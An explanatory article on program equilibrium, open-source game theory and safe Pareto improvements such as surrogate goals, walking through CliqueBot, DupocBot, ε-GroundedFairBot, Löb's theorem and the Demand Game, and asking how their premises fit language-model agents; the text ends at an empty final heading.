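# Do program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements apply to language-model agents?

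## What is a program game, and what is a language-model agent?

Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Program equilibrium describes the stable outcomes that can arise when people act through computer programs that read one another's code. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Both offer ways to avoid outcomes that everyone regrets, such as when a threat fails and someone carries it out. The programs in the proofs are often only a few lines long, but the software that acts for people is increasingly a language-model agent, which is a neural network trained to continue text, plus the code that lets it send messages, spend money or edit files. Whether the results apply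 to such an agent depends on what their proofs assume about the players.

### Games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason. A player's strategy may be a single action, or it may be "mixed", meaning the player picks among actions at random with set probabilities. When strategies are mixed, players are assumed to care about their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies at which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. The definition requires only this stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

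The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this shape at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A version with disk space, from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, is closer to the present subject. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private storage to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other shares. With sharing as "cooperate" and refusing as "defect", the following payoffs have the right shape (A's comes first in each pair):

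| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 0, while mutual cooperation would give each 2. Economists call a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation a Pareto improvement, because at least one player gains and nobody loses.

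A player's minimax payoff, which matters later, is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In this game it is 0. If B defects, A can get at most 0, but B cannot push A below 0 because A can defect too.

### Program games

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, A cannot make her action depend on B's, because they choose at the same time. A program game changes what the players choose. Each submits a program. A computer runs each program with the text of the other as its input, and each program outputs an action, or probabilities over actions, for the original game. Let p be A's program, q be B's, and u be A's payoff in the original game. Then A's payoff from the submitted pair is

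U(p, q) = u( p(q), q(p) )

where p(q) is the action that p outputs after reading q. B's payoff has the same form. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the choices are programs.

This game differs from the original because of the term q(p). When A swaps one program for another, B's action may change as well as A's, because B's program reads the replacement. Suppose both have submitted programs that cooperate with each other, and A tries to switch to one that defects. If B's program responds to the new text by defecting, A gets at most 0 instead of 2. A therefore can't get 3 by switching, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round, where B has no later chance to retaliate. Programs that respond this way range from one that cooperates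 only with exact copies of itself to ones that search for a proof of what the other program will do. "Always defect" is still a legal program, though, and two players who both submit it are also in equilibrium, with 0 each.

Every program must also finish. Two programs that each run the other to see what it does could go on forever, and then U has no value. Tennenholtz avoided this with a small programming language that has no loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires every permitted program to stop and output an action when run on any other permitted program.

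The idea is decades older than the term. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport's argument in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered a game between idealised computers that first exchange numbers encoding their complete descriptions, but he still thought cooperation irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each wrote an algorithm that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He had in mind software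 that acts for users online, such as eBay's bidding proxies. His 2004 paper defined program equilibrium and proved that such equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff.

The players in a program game are the people who choose the programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes the higher-level game, which designers play by picking agents, from the game underneath, which the agents play. The paper calls the wider field open-source game theory and also applies it to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. The case for applying open-source game theory to AI is that Nash equilibrium and other standard concepts come from a theory developed without mutual transparency in mind. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests that these concepts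 may therefore be less relevant to AI agents whose source code other agents can obtain.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one bad equilibrium, bargaining tends to have many equilibria, and the parties can fail to settle on the same one. If two sides must divide something, a 60–40 split can be stable, and so can 40–60, provided each side expects the other to insist on it. When both insist on 60 percent, they get a conflict that neither wanted. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how this could happen between two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent before either can check what the other has done.

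A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the demands unchanged and makes the conflict less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a threat. Bob, the principal, is the party whose interests are at stake, and he has handed some business decisions to an AI agent, the delegate. Alice wants Bob out of a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. If the delegate refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob suffers the damage. Suppose Bob instead instructs the delegate to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead of running the advertisements.

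Suppose the delegate gives in with probability p (now a number, not a program). Let v be the value of Bob's exit to Alice, c Bob's loss from exiting, and h the harm the advertisements would do him. The advertisements are worth nothing to Alice in themselves. Under the old threat, Alice expects pv − 100(1 − p), and Bob expects to lose pc + h(1 − p). Under the new one, Alice expects the same, because she still pays $100 if the delegate refuses, and the delegate is just as likely to give in. Bob's expected loss falls to pc. So Bob does better whenever there is any chance of refusal, and Alice does no worse whatever the value of p.

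That last point is what makes the improvement "safe". Nobody needs to estimate how the delegate would have bargained or agree on who deserves the market. DiGiovanni's informal definition similarly says that the change makes all the agents better off "regardless of their original strategies". *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which develops the formal theory, requires only that no agent be worse off, so Alice's unchanged payoff does not disqualify the example.

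The added concern about burnt money is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that threats can target and that is harmless to Bob if thwarted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates the proposal to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann the following year. Bob could instead bind the delegate never to yield to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but to set the price he would have to judge how strong her position is. The surrogate goal avoids both difficulties, but Alice has to believe that the delegate treats the two threats alike. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider instructions that are public and binding, so that each side can see what the other's delegate has been told, and show that players can implement an SPI as a program equilibrium.

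### The parts of a language-model agent

Suppose that Bob's delegate is a language-model agent. Its innermost layer is the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the network's design, determine what the model computes. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights by training it further on chosen examples. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that a model by itself can only generate text.

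An agent also includes text and ordinary code around the model. The system prompt is text that the operator puts before everything else the model receives. It describes the model's role, its goals and what it may agree to on Bob's behalf. The operator can rewrite it in a minute without changing the weights. The scaffold is the code that assembles the full prompt, sends it to the model, reads the output, acts on it, adds the result to the text and repeats until the task is done. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format. Below, "scaffold" means the code.

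Tools are actions that the scaffold can carry out when the model's output requests them, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a payment. They are the agent's only way to affect anything beyond its own text. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The scaffold also handles memory. The model's weights normally stay the same while the agent works, so a similar threat Alice made last month can influence today's answer only if the scaffold saved a note about it and puts that note back into the prompt. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes maintaining state and resuming interrupted work among the functions of the layer around the model.

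A surrogate goal could go into any of several layers of an agent, and Oesterheld and colleagues tried more than one. They wrote it into the prompt, and they fine-tuned a model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat. They also built a scaffold that calls the model three times with separate prompts. The first call detects a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and the third decides how to respond. All of these methods produce "Bob's agent", but only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

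The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so a small early difference can grow. The same message from Alice can therefore lead to a concession on one run and a refusal on another. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, Oesterheld and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to calculate the probability that the model concedes, even with full access to the weights, because that probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to a concession. In practice, they run the model many times and count how often it concedes.

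A model also seldom runs as just one copy. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own prompt, memory and task, and a single set of weights can serve many instances at once. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a lead agent hands work to several teammates that run in parallel and coordinate. Bob's delegate could be a team of this kind. Alice's delegate could even run on the same weights as Bob's, under a different system prompt.

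### Three premises

The payoff formula for a program game, U(p, q) = u(p(q), q(p)), rests on three assumptions about the players, and a feature of deployed agents casts doubt on each.

Mutual readability is the assumption that p takes the complete, real q as its input. Deployed agents are opaque. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know little more than which company made it. Operators can also keep the system prompt and the scaffold private. Size is another obstacle. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that if the programs are neural networks, at least one of them must take in a network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. For an SPI, Alice may not need to read all of Bob's delegate, but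 she must find out how it would respond to a threat she has not yet made.

The formula also gives each player a single decision procedure, so q(p) is a definite action or a definite set of probabilities. A language-model agent may not fit this description, because it can have many instances and their prompts, notes and scaffolds are easy to change. The instance that Alice's side examined on Monday may have a different prompt and different notes from the one that answers on Tuesday, and the operator may have edited the scaffold in between. Randomness alone is not a problem, since Tennenholtz's programs may randomise too.

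u represents fixed preferences, so it has to stay the same whichever programs the players submit and however the choice is worded. In a program game, u belongs to the principal, and the program need not have any preferences. With a surrogate goal, the delegate's own preferences matter too, because Bob adds one and relies on the others to stay unchanged. A language model's choices depend on both its training and its prompt, and can change with the prompt's wording. Oesterheld and colleagues designed their three-call scaffold to address this problem. They suspected that a prompt explaining surrogate goals might make the model answer more like a game-theory text, or make it less inclined to give in because it would read that no real harm would follow. They therefore left surrogate goals out of the call that makes the decision.

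## How do programs cooperate by reading each other's source code?

A program can base its decision on its opponent's source code by comparing the code with a text it already has, searching for a proof of what the code will do, or running the code and checking its output. All three methods can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but they require quite different things from the opponent.

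### Comparing

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot, given the opponent's source code:
    if the opponent's text is identical to CliqueBot's text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

A program can contain instructions for printing its own text, so CliqueBot can compare its opponent's text with its own without outside help. When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and both programs cooperate. If one player switches to any other text, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so both players submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium.

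Tennenholtz extended this trick to games in general to prove the 2004 result about minimax payoffs. The result is a folk theorem, meaning a theorem about which payoffs equilibria can produce. The achievable payoffs are those the players could reach by each choosing a mixed strategy independently. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also states the converse as part of the theorem, that no program equilibrium gives any other payoffs.

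In the two-player construction, both players submit the same text, which lists the agreed strategy for each side. Each program plays its own side's strategy if the opponent's text matches. Otherwise it plays a strategy that holds the opponent down to the minimax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less than that, because the player could switch to a program that guarantees at least the minimax payoff whatever the opponent submits, such as "always defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

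The theorem covers lopsided deals as well as fair ones. Suppose the agreed text has A always cooperate and B cooperate half the time. A then gets ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, and B gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Both are above 0, so this is an equilibrium too. The theorem does not determine which text the players will settle on.

Comparison is also brittle, because two programs with the same purpose defect against each other if their texts differ at all. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld gave two examples. One programmer might leave an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that gets hard when they write their programs at different times, or when the programs do much more than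 play one small game. Looser comparisons can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament around 2014 in which many programs checked the opponent's text for particular words. He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Researchers informally call a program "robust" if its behaviour doesn't depend on superficial details of how the source code it reads is written. Oesterheld told Filan that people usually don't formalise the term, and that a game theorist who came to Oesterheld's conference poster found this strange.

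### Proving

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", goes by what the opponent's text implies. It has a budget k, which is the length of the longest proof it will consider:

```
DupocBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    for every string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that
           the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
            cooperate and stop
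    defect
```

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev. Barasz and colleagues published it in 2014 under the name FairBot, for idealised programs with unlimited time to search for proofs.

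A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so with a sound system it never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. No opponent can get 3 against it, so the most anyone can get is 2. If two copies cooperate, neither player can do better by switching to another program.

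Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, as long as k is large enough. This result is easy to miss because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and a proof that kept following this loop would never fit into k characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search would end without a proof and both would defect.

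Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why two copies of DupocBot cooperate. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot", and ignore the search budget for now. If P has a proof, the search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, which makes P true. So "if P is provable, then P" follows from the code alone, and the system can prove it without first determining whether P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

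Löb's theorem can look like a way of getting something for nothing, so its proof is worth following. A standard construction supplies a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "S is provable". Together with S, that yields P, so P is provable as well.
2. DupocBot's code already gives "if P is provable, then P". Hence, if S is provable, then P.
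3. But "if S is provable, then P" is what S amounts to. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore a proof of S.
4. So S is provable, and by step 2, P follows.

The system can carry out every step itself. It never has to work through the endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves", because one self-referring sentence replaces it.

With a budget, the finished proof also has to fit into k characters. In 2019, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length and guarantees that the proof fits when k is above some threshold. The proof has to include the number k, but writing k takes only about log k symbols, so a large enough budget exceeds the length of the proof.

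Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to defection. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CupodBot with a large budget defect against each other, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". This happens even though CupodBot sounds like the friendlier program and never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that really do defect. With a small budget, such as k = 10, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that fact fits into ten characters. With a budget of a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

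Programs that randomize can still usually cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q = 0.95.

Cooperation can fail when code is hard to reason about. If the proof that an opponent will cooperate is too long, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Searching for a proof can also be slow, because going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program that tries the right proof first finishes almost at once. They concede that the right proof depends on how the programmers wrote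 both programs, so there is a trade-off between speed and the ability to cooperate with programs written differently.

DupocBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent searches for proofs too, this means proving that the opponent's search will fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove that without the added assumption that it is consistent, so PrudentBot makes this second check in a stronger system. With unlimited time, two PrudentBots cooperate.

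### What Lean has checked

Even the people who invent programs like these can easily make mistakes about them. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They list its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a large enough budget, the program defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", it defects, which makes the conditional trivially true. So the conditional is provably true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does have a proof, and the program defects.

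Duclaux and colleagues checked this and all their other results in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, verifies each step of a proof. Their formalization runs to about 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, which doesn't affect its reliability because the kernel checks all proofs in the same way. A sceptical reader still has to examine the ten definitions that the results depend on. More than half the lines prove one fact used in the bounded Löb theorem, that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough.

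Critch and colleagues' best-known case is DupocBot against CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Symmetry between the programs isn't enough to prove that they do opposite things. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot produces CupodBot, but the swap leaves the proof checker unchanged, so a statement about cooperating might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defecting.

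Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two actions in any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. If DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays b, then swapping the actions everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so CupodBot now plays the opposite of a and DupocBot plays the opposite of b. This is the original match with the players listed in the other order, so b must be the opposite of a. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. Soundness rules out the first case, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every budget, for payoffs of 3 and −1 respectively.

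The Lean library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs if each program is also paired with itself. Lean has confirmed the outcomes of 69 pairs, and the other nine are open for similar reasons. For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof within k characters that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. No such proof exists for DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. A person can see this from the code, but DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, also within k characters, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That proof would have to show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and it is not known whether k characters are enough. If they are, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3.

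Some proof searches are certain to fail. One example is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. In a sound system, the search therefore fails and the program defects. The statement "This program defects" is then true but has no proof within the budget. For the nine open pairs, Duclaux and colleagues show that a successful search would settle an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction. The same problem affects PrudentBot. A version with a budget exists, but it is not known whether two copies of it cooperate.

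Even where cooperation is an equilibrium, "always defect" against itself is one too, so it matters which of them players are likely to reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight of their programs, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than average. They used the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma above. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer for the open pairs, 959 did. This is encouraging for DupocBot, though only among eight programs that the researchers picked, and with proof searches that cost nothing. (They also ran the experiment with programs that see each other only in part.)

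### Running

Why bother with proofs when a program could simply run its opponent and copy what it does? The obstacle is the endless regress of two programs that run each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

```
ε-GroundedFairBot, given the opponent's source code:
    with probability ε: cooperate and stop
    otherwise: run the opponent on ε-GroundedFairBot's source code
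               and do what it does
```

When two copies of the program play each other, each run in the chain has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both players always cooperate. Each player's decision takes 1/ε program runs on average, counting the first. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This program copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of an earlier round.

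The value of ε also determines how much a defector can gain. Against a program that always defects, ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of 3ε. It would get 2 by cooperating, so always defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3.

Nor does defecting only some of the time. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. Then ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, the opponent's average payoff is three times that probability minus p, which comes to

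3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

When ε is below 2/3, this rises with p to a maximum of 2 at p = 1, so full cooperation is the best reply and two copies of the program are in equilibrium. At exactly 2/3, every p gives 2, so full cooperation is still a best reply. In practice one would choose a much smaller ε. At ε = 0.1, a constant defector earns 0.3 and each decision takes ten runs on average. At ε = 0.01, the defector earns 0.03, but each decision takes a hundred runs on average. Unlike DupocBot, the program loses an average of ε per game to defectors.

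The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. This assumption holds in a program game because the opponent receives the same input both times.

A program that simulates its opponent doesn't have to understand the opponent's code, and it treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that simulation can therefore be used on programs too complex to prove things about, including large neural networks. Oesterheld has also argued that running an opponent takes less computation than proving things about it, although Critch and colleagues think a well-ordered proof search could take even less.

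The original ε-GroundedFairBot may never stop when there are more than two players. With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, and when ε is below one half they can multiply forever. At ε = 0.1, the chance that the process ever stops is at most one in nine. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer fix this by having each program draw a random depth before it simulates anything. Each program then controls the random numbers that its simulated programs receive, so that they always draw a smaller depth and the simulations must end. If all the programs can also read one shared sequence of random numbers, the repaired version can sustain every outcome allowed by Tennenholtz's theorem in which each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

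Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't sustain some outcomes that programs comparing each other's text can. In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. One lawyer can do nothing about a defector, so to deter him the other two must each hire one, which leaves all three pirates with 9. Their programs must therefore both detect the defection at the same time. If each program draws its simulation depth separately, one may simulate far enough to see the defection while the other doesn't. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs relying purely on simulation can't sustain 10 each under these conditions, although programs that compare texts can.

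One simulation can be too few even with two players. In another of the paper's games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. Player 2 could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It passes the test with probability ¾ and then earns ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = $3 on average, so its overall average is $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1's program runs player 2's program twice and requires it to return $4 both times, the same program passes with probability 9/16 and earns about $1.69 on average, and no other rate of keeping everything would earn player 2 more than $2.

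Programs that search for proofs about their opponent can also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponent. Oesterheld shows this for DupocBot and ε-GroundedFairBot with another use of Löb's theorem. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, ε-GroundedFairBot does too, either by chance or by copying DupocBot's move. So if there is a proof that ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. CliqueBot defects against both programs. DupocBot defects in return, and ε-GroundedFairBot defects too, except for its ε chance of cooperating.

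| Method | Example | What it needs from the opponent | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | CliqueBot | The exact text, identical to one agreed in advance | An extra space, or the same rule in other words |
| Proving | DupocBot | Source code from which a short proof of cooperation follows | Cooperation that is real but has no proof within the budget |
| Running | ε-GroundedFairBot | A copy that runs, stops, and behaves as it would in the real game | A copy that can tell a test from the real game, or too few test runs |

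## What must be true of agents for a safe Pareto improvement to work?

CliqueBot, DupocBot and ε-GroundedFairBot all aim at an outcome that their designers picked in advance. Picking one is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone expects mutual defection and prefers mutual cooperation. It is harder in Chicken, where each side wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if both stand firm. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if each expects to win, there may be no fixed deal that both consider an improvement. Players who don't expect to win also have a reason to claim that they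 do.

An SPI avoids this dispute because it leaves the demands unchanged, but it works only if the agents meet several conditions. Most of these are versions of the three premises behind program games: transparency (each side can read what it needs to know about the other), unity (each side has one decision procedure) and preferences (what each side wants stays fixed).

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, principals hand a game Γ to delegates whom they trust to play it well. Π(Γ) stands for the outcome when the delegates play Γ. The principals don't know what it will be, and may not even be able to put probabilities on it. They can, however, tell the delegates to play a modified game Γˢ, with fewer actions and different payoffs. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

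u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u is the principal's real payoff, which may differ from the payoff that the delegate has been told to pursue. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of ending up better off.

Their main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or not (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

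| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An army is worth having whatever the other side does, so both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. The delegates, Alice and Bob, will therefore reach one of the four outcomes at the top left, which include a war that gives each country a payoff of -3.

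Now suppose both countries tell their delegates to raise no army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. Its real value is 1 to each. The delegates then face this game:

| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed corner. If the delegates play both games the same way, they will make clashing unarmed demands exactly when they would have gone to war. In those cases, each country will get 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

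Suppose each delegate independently demands with probability ¼, which is the armed game's only symmetric equilibrium. War then has probability 1/16, and each country expects 0.75 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones. If the delegates demand half the time, each country expects 0 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones. The expected gain is always four times the probability that both demand, so it can't be negative.

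Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could send an army and get 5. So each submits a program that plays the modified game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise makes an armed demand. A country that submits anything else then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this works for any SPI, provided that the default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Their programs include a command that amounts to "play this game as well as you can", so only the instructions have to be transparent, not how the delegate carries them out.

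### What the delegates have to do

The argument relies on two assumptions about Π, the delegates' way of playing.

The first assumption is that delegates never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. This mostly concerns preferences, since a delegate must pursue the payoffs it has been given. It also concerns unity, since Oesterheld and Conitzer note that in most games the delegates must not be able to make further commitments, delegate again or play repeatedly. For example, a delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma that could itself submit a copy of CliqueBot might well cooperate, even though cooperation is strictly dominated.

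The second requirement is isomorphic play. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched one to one so that each player's payoffs agree, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant. Once the delegates have dropped all dominated actions, they must play isomorphic games in matching ways. This too concerns preferences, because only payoffs, not labels, may influence the choice. The obvious counterexample is Thomas Schelling's focal points, which are options people coordinate on because their name or context makes them stand out. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game, and they assume that there is none. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which typically learns about the game from a description in words.

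The two assumptions are at least consistent. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who each own an infinitely long book. It has one page for every game without dominated actions, counting isomorphic games as one, and each page recommends an action. To play a game, a delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and translates the recommendation back into the original game's labels. These delegates satisfy both assumptions, however good or bad the advice is.

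Isomorphic play is harder to rely on when the delegates know the countries' real payoffs. By those payoffs, an unarmed demand is always better than refraining. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Alice has to treat the clash as worth −3 even though she may know it is harmless. If she acts on that knowledge, she will always demand, and if Bob still follows his instructions and gives way, Bobbesia may do worse than by default. With a human delegate, Aliceland can make the −3 real by signing a contract to pay Alice according to the modified table.

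Sometimes only one side has to bind its delegate. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, two robots each choose between two projects. Robot 1 can also steal a shared resource, which Robot 2 can guard. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards. Depending on which projects the robots choose, their owners get (2, 4), (1, 1), (1, 1) or (4, 2). Robot 1's owner can commit it not to steal and give it payoffs that make the choice of project look the same as before. Robot 2 then does better by not guarding, and the four outcomes become (3, 5), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (5, 3). Both owners gain in every case, though only Robot 1's owner made a commitment. A surrogate goal also requires only one owner to commit.

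Both examples work because the original game happens to contain a less harmful copy of its own difficult part. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a copy exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for all large games. The search becomes easy if the delegates can play a "token game" with made-up actions, which the principals' instructions translate into real ones.

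### Renegotiation programs

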